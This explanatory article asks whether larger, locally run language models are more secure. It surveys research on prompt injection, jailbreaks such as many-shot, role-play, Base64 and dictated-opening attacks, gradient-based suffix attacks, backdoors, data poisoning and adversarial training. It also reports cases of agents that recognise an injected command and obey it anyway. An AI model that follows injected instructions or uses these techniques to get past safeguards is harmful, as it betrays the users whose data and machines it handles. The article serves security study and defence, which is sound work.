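# Are Larger Language Models More Secure Than Smaller Ones? Model Size and Security in Locally Run Models

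## What the question means and what is being compared

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets the values of its parameters, also called weights, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. A 7B model has seven billion. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. A local model is an open-weight model that runs on the user's own hardware. With a hosted model, the user sends text over a network to a provider, which keeps the weights and controls the filters around the model.

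Owners of local models are often told that bigger models are harder to attack. OpenClaw is a program that lets a language model read mail, browse the web and run commands. Its manual page *Prompt injection* warns that smaller and cheaper models are easier to hijack, and tells owners to use "the latest-generation, best-tier model" for any bot with access to tools or files. Its setup guide, *Local models*, recommends downloading the largest available build. Migdal (2025), in *The security paradox of local LLMs*, also attributes the weakness of local models to their being smaller and less capable.

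If larger models are more secure, attacks should fail more often after an owner replaces an 8B model with a 32B one, or switches from a local model to a hosted frontier model (one of the most capable on the market). Going from 8B to 32B within one developer's range mainly changes the number of parameters. Switching to a hosted model also changes the training, the release date and the surrounding software, so a large gain in security would not show that the number of parameters caused it.

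### What "bigger" can mean

Even the parameter count is ambiguous. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, called its active parameters. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 family includes a dense 31B model and a 26B mixture-of-experts model that activates about 4B parameters per token. The mixture-of-experts model needs as much memory as a dense 26B model but does roughly as much arithmetic as a dense 4B one. It is not obvious whether total or active parameters matter more for security.

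People also call a model bigger when its developer used more computing power to train it. Training compute grows with the number of parameters and the amount of training text, which tend to rise together. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US standards institute NIST (2025) cites an estimate that a 520B model may need 11 trillion tokens of text to make the best use of its training compute. Models with more parameters and more training data are usually more capable. Benchmarks measure this capability, and it is often what people mean by a "bigger" or "better" model.

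Release date also complicates comparisons by size, because a newer small model can outscore an older, larger one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists the 32B version of Qwen2.5, from September 2024, at 47% on GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions. An 8B model that DeepSeek released the following May scored 61%, though it also differs in writing out its reasoning before it answers. Among models released up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that those small enough to run on a single gaming card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, with the caveat that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

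A larger model is usually also more capable and more extensively trained, and if it is a developer's flagship, it is probably recent too. It may also have had more post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and resist attacks. Post-training can include adversarial training, where developers attack the model and train it on the results. Of all these differences, adversarial training seems the most likely to affect security directly, but you can't tell from a parameter count whether a model has had any. The phrase "latest-generation, best-tier" combines all these properties, so it is reasonable advice for choosing a model but hard to test as a claim about size.

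### Why local models mostly fall between 7B and 32B

Memory limits the size of the models people can run locally. Released weights are commonly stored at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so a 32B model takes about 64 GB, twice the capacity of a top gaming card with 32 GB. Quantisation reduces this by storing the weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits per parameter, the 32B model takes about 16 GB, and a 7B model takes 3.5 GB instead of 14 GB. Published requirements are slightly higher. Google lists 69.9 GB for the 31B Gemma 4 at 16 bits, 34.9 GB at 8 bits and 17.5 GB at 4 bits, including a 20% allowance for overhead. The 26B mixture-of-experts model still needs 14.4 GB at 4 bits because all its parameters must be in memory, even though it uses few of them for each token.

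Besides its weights, a model needs memory for a cache of intermediate results, which grows with every token it reads or writes. Epoch AI estimates the largest model that fits on one card by adding up the weights (0.54 bytes per parameter at 4 bits), about 7 GB of cache for a text of 8,000 tokens, and 2 GB for the software. That gives a ceiling of roughly 27B on a 24 GB card and 40B on a 32 GB card. At 20,000 tokens the cache reaches about 16 GB, and the same calculation gives ceilings of about 11B and 25B. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by calling tools over many steps, can easily read that much in web pages and files. People who run agents have the most reason to worry about attacks, but the larger cache leaves them room only for smaller models.

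A 7B model fits on a 24 GB card at its full 16 bits per weight, but a 32B model needs compression to about 4 bits to run on any gaming card. Someone who moves from 7B to 32B will therefore often change the precision of the weights as well as their number.

### Who attacks, and what for

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) defines security in terms of an adversary's ability to exploit an agent in its deployment, as distinct from broader safety concerns such as toxic or unreliable output. Under this definition, a model is insecure if a stranger can get it to send them the user's tax records by hiding an instruction in a web page. Inventing a drug dosage for an honest user is a safety failure instead, because no adversary is involved.

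Three kinds of attacker matter for a language model, each with a different goal. The first is a user who jailbreaks the model to get output that the developer trained it to refuse. NIST classes this as misuse enablement, in which the attacker tries to get around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on it.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the model without interacting with it directly. The attacker plants instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, a document or a web page, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's. The attacker may want to steal private data, slant a summary, or get the agent to run a command on the user's machine. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and compares it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

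The third attacker is a supplier who tampers with the weights. They can publish a useful model that contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. NIST cites research in which backdoors persisted after downstream users fine-tuned the model (trained it further for their own purposes) or gave it more safety training. The developer may also be a victim, because developers gather training text from across the internet. An outsider can buy a lapsed domain that a dataset still links to and put poisoned text there.

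Jailbreaking is the least of these worries for someone who runs a model only for themselves. An owner who wants the refusals gone can usually remove them. NIST lists fine-tuning that removes refusal behaviour among the attacks that access to open weights makes possible. Resistance to jailbreaks begins to matter when the owner lets other people use the model, for example in a group chat or on a customer help page.

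Injected instructions are a danger even on a machine that nobody else can log in to. OpenClaw's developers note that restricting who may message a bot does not help if the bot reads search results, attachments or pasted logs written by strangers. They add that a smaller model is usually fine for a chat-only assistant with trusted input and no tools, which implies that the risk depends on what the model reads and can do. Tampered weights are also a bigger problem for people who run models locally than for customers of hosted models, because local users choose which file to download and which source to trust, often from among many repackaged copies.

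Open weights also let anyone targeting a popular local model obtain an identical copy and use its weights and gradients to develop an attack (a white-box attack) before trying it on a victim. Attackers targeting a hosted model can normally only send queries and study the replies. This difference applies whether the model has 7B or 700B parameters.

Much of the research on model size measures resistance to jailbreaks, and the results only partly apply to prompt injection. To resist a jailbreak, a model has to recognise that a request is harmful, but an injected instruction may be an ordinary one, such as forwarding a file, that is wrong to follow only because of who wrote it.

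### Attack success rate and its denominators

Nearly every comparison of models uses the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Studies differ in what they count as one attack. Suppose testers set a model 10 tasks, write five different attacks for each, and run every attack four times because the model's output varies from run to run. That makes 50 attacks and 200 attempts. Against model A, 12 attempts succeed, from eight attacks across four tasks. Against model B, 20 attempts succeed, all on one task where every attack works every time.

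| What the testers count | Total | Model A: successes | Model A: ASR | Model B: successes | Model B: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 | 12 | 6% | 20 | 10% |
| Attacks that worked at least once | 50 | 8 | 16% | 5 | 10% |
| Tasks on which any attack worked | 10 | 4 | 40% | 1 | 10% |

Model A looks safer when measured by attempts but four times worse when measured by tasks, and both counts are correct. The rate per attempt describes an agent that meets a hostile page once, while the rate per task is more relevant when an attacker can email the same inbox all month and needs only one message to get through.

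An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how many attempts are allowed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 98% over 392 attempts. The number 392 comes from a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, in which one jailbreak method scored 89% with 392 responses per request and another scored 31% with only one. If a larger model halved the chance per attempt to 0.5%, an attacker with 392 attempts would still succeed about 86% of the time.

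Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat a set of harmful requests with no jailbreak added. They repeated each request up to 50 times, at a setting that makes the model's output more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study that drew only one response to each request reported 31%, using a similar but not identical judge.

The measured success rate of an attack also depends on how success is judged. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection against agents, a language model judge classed 19.6% of runs as compromised, while a simpler automatic rule classed 15.4% of the same runs that way. Such a gap does little harm to a comparison if it is the same for every model, but it may differ. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet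 the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge mostly misses real failures in the first system and mostly reports false ones in the second. Small and large models differ in how long and how coherent their answers are, so comparisons between sizes are exposed to this error.

Finally, a test may use a fixed list of attacks or adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the model and its defence. A low ASR on a fixed list shows only that most of those attacks failed.

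### Three comparisons

The clearest evidence on size comes from comparing models within a family, where one developer has released several sizes with closely similar training. This removes most other explanations for a difference in security, but it does not completely isolate parameter count, because larger models are usually trained with more compute and the developer may post-train each size slightly differently.

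Comparisons across model families are more common but provide weaker evidence. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026), a study of models that assess safety notices for pilots, ran the same set of attacks on seven open-weight models from 8B to 120B. Results ranged from 52.9% to 63.9%, with overlapping margins of error, and the 8B and 70B Llama models were less than a point apart. This is fair evidence against a strong effect of size in this task, though some models had four times the token budget of others. *RIPA* (2026), which tested attacks on robots controlled by language models, found a smaller model more resistant than a larger one. A 70B Llama model gave way to every type of injection in every run, while an older 8B Llama model completely resisted the most direct type and failed on the two types that imitate prompt formatting. The researchers caution that size in their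 test is confounded with model family, alignment procedure and provider. They take the result as proof that scale alone does not make a model robust, which one counterexample is enough to show, and make no claim about the general trend.

Comparing a local model with a hosted service is closest to the choice an owner faces, but it gives the least information about the effect of parameter count. A hosted service may run guard models, separate models that screen inputs and outputs, so the test compares a whole system with a bare model, as Bazinska and colleagues note of their own rankings. Some of the difference also comes from software outside any model. Chat software uses special tokens to mark where the system's instructions end and the user's message begins. OpenClaw's developers report that some self-hosted servers treat these tokens as genuine when they appear in a web page, which lets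 the page's author forge a system message. Hosted providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic clean their inputs on arrival. Replacing an 8B model with a 32B one on the same faulty server would not fix the vulnerability.

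## Theoretical reasons why size could help or hurt

A model's size can affect how often it follows an attacker's instructions and how well it carries them out. Researchers have argued both that extra parameters should help security and that they should hurt it. They developed most of these arguments for image classifiers or jailbreaks, not for agents that read hostile web pages.

### Fitting data smoothly takes more parameters

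*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives a mathematical reason why a robust model may have to be large. It considers a model that turns an input of d numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into a single output. The paper measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. If the constant is low, an attacker who slightly alters a few pixels cannot change the output much.

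Fitting n data points generally takes about n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting noisy points smoothly takes about n × d. More precisely, if a model with p parameters fits the data more closely than the noise level, then its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

√(nd / p)

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely it fits. Quadrupling the parameters halves this minimum.

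The proof assumes that the model's output varies smoothly with its parameters, that none of the parameters is enormous, that the labels contain some noise, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Isoperimetry is a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. A nearly constant function is very unlikely to match n noisy labels. If its Lipschitz constant is L, the probability is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging this gives the formula above.

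Image classifiers roughly fit this pattern. Bubeck and Sellke cite an earlier experiment on handwritten digits in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters. They also estimate that a robust classifier for ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call this whole comparison "highly speculative".

The law transfers poorly to language models. It gives the minimum size a model needs to be smooth, but a model above that size can still be fragile. The minimum also depends on the amount of data. The estimate NIST cites for a 520B model works out to about 21 tokens of training text per parameter. If each token counts as a data point, doubling both parameters and text doesn't change the number of data points per parameter (n/p), so the bound stays the same. A model with so much text per parameter is also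 unlikely to fit that text below the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke note that their conclusion doesn't apply if training stops before that point.

Later work has changed the law's assumptions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension of the law to the losses commonly used to train classifiers, which removes one obstacle. But *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that for general distributions, about n parameters may be enough, rather than nd.

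A more basic difficulty is that a prompt injection adds a sentence with a clear meaning, which is not a small change to the input. The model usually reads the sentence correctly, and its mistake is to obey it. The law is more relevant to attacks that append an optimised string of nonsense, though even there the inputs are discrete tokens rather than continuous pixel values.

### Recognising an attack

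A less formal argument for size is that a more capable model interprets context better. It should be more likely to recognise that a command in a product review came from a stranger, or that an innocent-sounding request has a harmful purpose. This argument holds only if recognition improves with size and a model that recognises an attack will resist it.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested both. The researchers collected injections from real web pages, picked 100, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, giving them each page in four formats, from plain text to the raw server response. They checked all 5,200 outputs by hand.

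| Models | Runs | Followed the injection | Pointed out the injection | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium open | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large open | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed, size unknown | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

The small models flagged the fewest injections and followed the most, which supports the first premise. But the large open models flagged fewer injections than the medium ones and followed twice as many, so the benefit did not keep growing with size. Each size class contains only a few models, from different families.

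Most of the small models' disadvantage came from plain text, where they followed 8.0% of injections, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other classes. Many of the injections were invisible to human visitors. Page markup contains clues that text is hidden, and stronger models made better use of them. The small models' overall rate may also understate their vulnerability, because long pages often exceeded their context window (the amount of text a model can read at once), and a model that crashes before producing a summary can't follow an injection it might otherwise have followed.

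The second premise is weaker. In six runs a model identified the injection and complied anyway, for instance by warning the user about the page and then switching to German as the page instructed. Developers have to train a model not to follow the injections it recognises. Size could still help indirectly if larger models learn this from fewer adversarial examples, which experiments would have to test.

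### Safety training covers less than the model can do

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, argued that scaling alone would not stop jailbreaks for two reasons, one of which they call competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. For example, the attacker might tell the model to begin its answer by cheerfully agreeing. That instruction is harmless in itself, but a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation of such an opening. GPT-4 complied with 22% of 32 harmful requests when the attack dictated this kind of opening, and with 6% when it dictated a neutral greeting instead.

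Wei and colleagues trace this conflict to the training objective. In the method behind GPT-4's predecessors, safety training includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. The developer therefore has to trade safety against pretrained behaviour, however many parameters the model has.

The other reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model learns abilities that safety training does not cover. Wei and colleagues encoded harmful requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not understand them, and its responses were unclear 91% of the time and harmful 3% of the time. GPT-4 could read them, and 34% of its responses were harmful, so its extra capability gave attackers a new route.

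Role-play attacks showed the opposite trend. The most effective one worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% to GPT-4. It never worked on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which seems to have had training against harmful role play. Other attacks still worked on Claude, and an attacker who could try 28 different attacks succeeded on every request against all three models.

These comparisons are at most weak evidence about the effect of size, because OpenAI has not published the models' parameter counts and their training differed. The argument is also compatible with a developer broadening safety training as a model's abilities grow, which Wei and colleagues recommend under the name "safety-capability parity". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist one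 at a time.

Both ideas also apply to prompt injection, with some adjustment. An injected command creates a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. A command hidden in an unusual encoding or language can only hijack a model that can read it.

### Behaviour that training weakens but does not remove

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general limit. It treats a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved component, with weight 1 − α. Safety training lowers α, but a prompt written in the style of the bad component raises that component's weight again, because the model adapts its predictions to the text it has read. Each sentence in that style multiplies the odds in favour of the bad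 component by about e^β, where β measures how easy the two components are to tell apart.

If α is above zero, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad component. The number of sentences sufficient for this is

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

where ε is the remaining gap between the two. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. Take the low end of both, so that α is about one in 66 million, and set ε to 0.1. The formula then gives 4.3 sentences. Making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer raises this only to 5.7.

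To test the theory, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable and used its output to attack the original. Their estimates implied that the attack would take about three sentences, which was close to the actual number. Open weights make this method practical for an attacker.

The bound has no term for model size. A larger model might have a smaller α if its safety training worked better, which would lengthen the attack. It might also separate good and bad behaviour more sharply, giving a larger β and a shorter attack. Wolf and colleagues found a hint that safety training itself increases β, which was about five times higher in the chat model than in the pretrained version. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

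The theorem's main weakness is its assumption that a real model splits into two components that stay distinguishable sentence after sentence. The experiment used a fine-tuned copy as a stand-in because nobody knows how to extract the true component. Even if the assumption holds, the result applies to every model with α above zero, so comparing a 32B model with an 8B one would require measuring α and β for both.

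### Learning from examples in the prompt

Larger models are often better at in-context learning, or picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) showed that an attacker could exploit this by filling a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adding a real harmful question at the end. The attack had no effect on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256.

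They measured how unlikely the harmful answer was by its average negative log-probability, which fell with the number of examples n according to a power law:

C × n^(−a) + K

Here C sets the starting level, a is the speed of learning and K is a floor. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger values of a and needed fewer examples. For example, suppose K is zero and the attack works once the quantity falls to an eighth of its value at one example. A model with a = 0.3 then needs 1,024 examples, while one with a = 0.5 needs 64.

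Safety training raised C but barely changed a. In the same made-up case, doubling C would raise the number of examples the faster learner needs from 64 to 256, which still fit in a long context window. Anil and colleagues therefore expected the attack to work better on larger models, unless developers found a fix that did not harm useful learning.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) later replicated the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run locally. But learning from harmful examples is probably not the whole explanation. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled the context of Llama and Qwen models with up to 128,000 tokens of various material. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, as did meaningless filler, and larger models were more vulnerable to the filler. Context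 length mattered more than content. Similarly, *Constitutional adapters* (2026) found that long harmless passages made a protective system prompt worse than none, while defences applied to the model's internal activations remained effective.

The original attack mostly fails against recent hosted models. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), harmful examples in plain question-and-answer form never worked on GPT-5.4, though the same content recast as an abstract pattern worked 58% of the time. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) also records a 0% success rate for 256 examples on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's filters rejected those prompts before the model could answer. Someone running a local model has no such filter unless they install one. A simpler defence is to add one example of safe behaviour to the end of the prompt, which *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*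 (2026) reports substantially reduced the attack's success on both open-weight and hosted models.

Larger models in one model family from 2023 were easier to attack with many-shot jailbreaking, but this doesn't establish that larger models are easier to attack now.

### Why a weak model can look secure

An attack on an agent succeeds only if the model follows the injected instruction and then manages to carry it out:

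ASR = chance of following × chance of executing, once it follows

Suppose a small model follows 60% of injections and completes the attacker's task in 30% of those cases. Its attack success rate (ASR) is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If a larger model follows 30% of injections but completes the task in 90% of those cases, its ASR is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The larger model follows half as many injections, but attacks on it succeed 1.5 times as often because it is three times as likely to complete the task after following one. It would have to follow fewer than 20% of injections to have the lower ASR.

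If the attacker's goal is instead a single simple action that both models can complete 90% of the time, the small model's ASR rises to 0.54 and the larger one's stays at 0.27. The small model's apparent security in the harder case came entirely from its inability to complete the attacker's task. It would disappear if the owner gave the model better tools or the attacker broke the task into easier steps.

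*AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of agents that use tools, found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Larger models had also been easier to attack on a prompt-injection task in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *AgentDojo* suggested that weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. In its results, which *CorrGRPO* (2026) reprints, Cohere's Command-R+ completed 25% of its ordinary tasks and had an ASR of 1%, while GPT-4o completed 69% and had an ASR of 48%. Capability did not fully explain the differences, since Claude 3 Opus completed 67% of tasks, nearly as many as GPT-4o, but had an ASR of only 11%.

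Some benchmarks measure whether an agent follows an attacker's instructions separately from whether it completes the attacker's task. *WASP*, which tests web agents, found that attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, although agents often failed to finish the attacker's task. The paper calls this "security by incompetence". *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025) tested agents that operate a whole computer. The agents attempted the attacker's task in up to 92.5% of cases, and every agent attempted more attacks than it completed.

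That protection shrinks as agents improve. In full tasks, Liao and colleagues measured an ASR of 83% for an agent built on Claude 4.5 Opus and 50% for one built on its stronger successor, Claude 4.6 Opus, which had better defences against injection. A more capable agent can therefore have a lower ASR if it is sufficiently less likely to follow injected instructions.

A jailbroken model may still give poor answers, which is the jailbreak equivalent of the execution term. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. An attacker who gets past a stronger model's refusals therefore gets more useful help.

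### What each argument predicts

The arguments make different predictions about a comparison in which the number of parameters grows and training otherwise stays much the same.

| Argument | Prediction for a larger model | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Law of robustness | Attacks that make small or meaningless changes to the input may work less often; no prediction for plainly worded injections | Optimised nonsense strings work equally well at every size |
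| Better recognition | The model follows fewer injections, especially when it can see where text came from | Larger models point out more attacks but follow just as many |
| Competing objectives | Little change, because the conflict comes from the training objective | Success falls steadily with size under the same safety training |
| Mismatched generalisation | Attacks in unusual encodings or formats work more often, until safety training covers them | Larger models resist these attacks as well as they resist plain requests |
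| Wolf and colleagues' bound | Some attack still works; its length may rise or fall | Longer prompts in the style of the bad behaviour stop having any effect |
| Learning from context | The attacker needs fewer examples | The number needed stays the same or rises with size |
| Following times executing | ASR can rise on complicated attacks while the chance of following falls | Weak models have a low ASR even when the attacker's task is trivial |

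## Experiments that vary size and compute while holding the rest fixed

Ganguli and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were somewhat harder to attack, but they compared only three sizes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested the effect of size directly, in what they describe as the first large public experiment of its kind. They attacked models spanning three orders of magnitude in size and recorded how much computing power each attack used. Then they trained the models to resist attacks and attacked them again.

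### Models, tasks and attacks

Pythia is the better controlled of the two model families that Howe and colleagues used. Its ten research models have 14M to 12B parameters and were all trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens of text. Howe and colleagues replaced each model's output layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that predicts one of two labels. This left classifiers of 7.6M to 11.6B parameters, which they fine-tuned on 20,000 examples of each task.

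The other family, Qwen2.5, which they tested from 0.5B to 14B, is more capable and closer to what people run at home. Its training is less uniform. They estimate that the 0.5B model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 10.5 trillion, so comparisons with the 0.5B model vary the training data as well as the size.

| Classification task | What the model decides | Accuracy before any attack, Pythia 7.6M | Pythia 11.6B |
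|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98% | 99% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86% | 96% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless | 59% | 69% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 88% | 96% |

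Small models make more mistakes even when nobody is attacking them, so Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful only on items the model had got right beforehand. If a small model classifies 430 of 500 film reviews correctly and an attack flips 215 of those, the attack success rate is 50%. Counting every wrong answer after the attack would give 57%, because it would include the 70 reviews the model had misclassified before the attack.

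They also ran one task in which the model writes free text. They gave StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, to the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which have had safety training, and GPT-4o judged whether each response answered the request. They counted only requests that the model had refused before the attack. The 14B model refused 98% of all the requests before the attack and the 0.5B model refused 56%, so the smallest model's ASR leaves out many requests that it answered without an attack.

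All three attacks add a short string of tokens, usually gibberish, to the end of the text. The baseline, RandomToken, adds ten random tokens. If the model still answers correctly, the attack draws ten new ones, up to 1,280 times.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is a white-box attack that uses the model's gradients to estimate which single-token changes to the string would push the model towards the wrong answer. In each round it tries 128 of the promising changes and keeps the best one.

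BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one token at a time, without using gradients. At each step it tries several continuations of the seven best strings so far and keeps the seven that bring the model closest to the wrong answer.

If the law of robustness carries over to language models, such strings should work less often on larger ones.

### Results without safety training

On IMDB, the prediction held. GCG succeeded almost every time against the 7.6M Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, the ASR was higher against the 6.7B model than against the 124M model. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. Howe and colleagues gave GCG ten rounds on some tasks and two on others to keep the success rates away from 0% and 100%, so the trend within a task is more informative than the rates themselves.

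Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers were similarly mixed. Larger models resisted attacks better on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam, and the trend on Helpful was unclear. Robustness differed less between sizes than in Pythia, partly because the range of sizes is narrower. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen's huge training set, much of it written by larger models, also contributes.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found no steady benefit from larger size either. It tested reward models, which score the quality of other models' answers, at 1B, 3B and 8B parameters. As far as the researchers knew, none had received adversarial training. The 3B model was generally the hardest to attack, and attacks that injected sentences worked more often as size increased.

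StrongREJECT was the exception in the Howe experiments, with the attack success rate falling steadily as the Qwen2.5 chat models got larger. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, because they believe larger models learn more from each example. The explanation is plausible, but StrongREJECT is also the only task that asks for free text, and they did not run it on versions of the same models without safety training.

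### What an attack costs at each size

Howe and colleagues found much cleaner trends when they varied the attacker's computing power. If ρ is the ASR and κ the compute spent, their results roughly follow

ρ / (1 − ρ) = c × κ^a

so the odds of success rise as a power of compute. As an example, take an attack that succeeds 10% of the time. With a = 1, doubling the compute raises this to 18%, and with a = 0.5 it raises it to 14%. Howe and colleagues measured compute as a share of what each model had cost to pretrain, which puts large and small models on the same scale. Larger models usually had a smaller a, though not always. When BEAST attacked Pythia on Spam, extra compute helped the attacker more against the larger models.

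In absolute terms, a larger model always takes more compute to attack, because every attempt has to run it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured this compute for jailbreaks on three sizes of the Qwen2.5 chat model. They compared GCG with two methods that need less compute. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request based on the target's replies. The template attack picks at random from ready-made tricks, such as role play, dictating how the reply begins, and encoding text in Base64. Wei and colleagues had already studied most of these tricks.

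| Attack | ASR within ten attempts, 0.5B | 3B | 7B | Increase in compute needed for 50% success, 0.5B to 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99% | 81% | 73% | 20 times |
| PAIR | 99% | 97% | 97% | 2.5 times |
| Templates | 99% | 98% | 94% | 2.8 times |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size gives strong protection against GCG and very little against templates. Even the protection against GCG is weaker than it looks from the 20-fold increase. Each GCG step runs the target on well over a hundred candidate strings, so a step takes almost 15 times as much compute on a model about 15 times larger. Most of the increase would have occurred even if the larger model had needed no more steps. An attacker can also avoid this compute by preparing the string on another model. Strings optimised on one open model worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3 8B.

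The same study includes the reverse experiment, which keeps the number of parameters fixed and changes the training. Tulu 3 is an 8B model whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. The template attack succeeded on 50% of requests after the model was trained on example answers, 67% after training on human preferences, and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The success rate thus differed by 40 percentage points between the first and last of these stages, compared with five points between the 0.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5.

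Even training meant to improve safety did not help against every attack. In a version of Qwen3 4B, extra safety training lowered PAIR's ASR from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this happened because the training used attacks written in ordinary language, which look nothing like the strings GCG produces.

### Adversarial training, round by round

Howe and colleagues then trained their classifiers against GCG. Each round had the same steps:

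1. Attack 200 training examples, using the model as it currently stands.
2. Add the results to a growing pool of attacked examples.
3. Train the model on 1,000 examples, of which up to 800 come from the pool and the rest are clean.
4. Save a copy for testing.

As the models became harder to fool, the researchers strengthened the attack from 8 to 64 GCG iterations. They gave the smallest model 60 rounds and the largest five, so that each size received a similar amount of compute.

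The training lowered the ASR at every size. On several tasks the rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it under 5%. Accuracy on clean examples usually held steady or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of resistance, but they needed more compute. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) estimated both trends by reanalysing the published data under a preregistered plan. It used eight Pythia models, from 7.6M to 2.6B parameters, to estimate the compute and examples needed to reduce GCG's success rate to 10% on the Spam task. The compute grew as N^0.60 and the number of examples fell as N^(−0.42), where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times the compute but only 38% as many examples. Pretraining that model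 on the same text would take ten times the compute, so adversarial training shrinks relative to pretraining, from about 0.3% of pretraining compute at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest.

These exponents are uncertain. The 95% interval for the compute exponent is 0.42 to 0.78, and the training recipe changed with model size. Small models went through more training rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably inflated their compute figures. Among the four smallest models, which shared one recipe, the estimate was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. All the models in the analysis are smaller than the ones people usually run locally.

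An owner who downloads a finished model doesn't pay for its adversarial training, so the number of examples matters more to them than the compute. If a developer trains every size on the same set of attacks, the larger model may end up more resistant. The experiments give some support to this indirect benefit of size, which had seemed possible in theory. But Howe and colleagues also found that large and small models improved at similar rates from their different starting points, so large models probably need fewer examples partly because they are more resistant to begin with.

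### Training against one attack and facing another

A developer can't know which attacks a model will face, so Howe and colleagues also tested their trained models against attacks that differed from those used in training. Models of all sizes held up against a longer run of GCG and BEAST, which is weaker.

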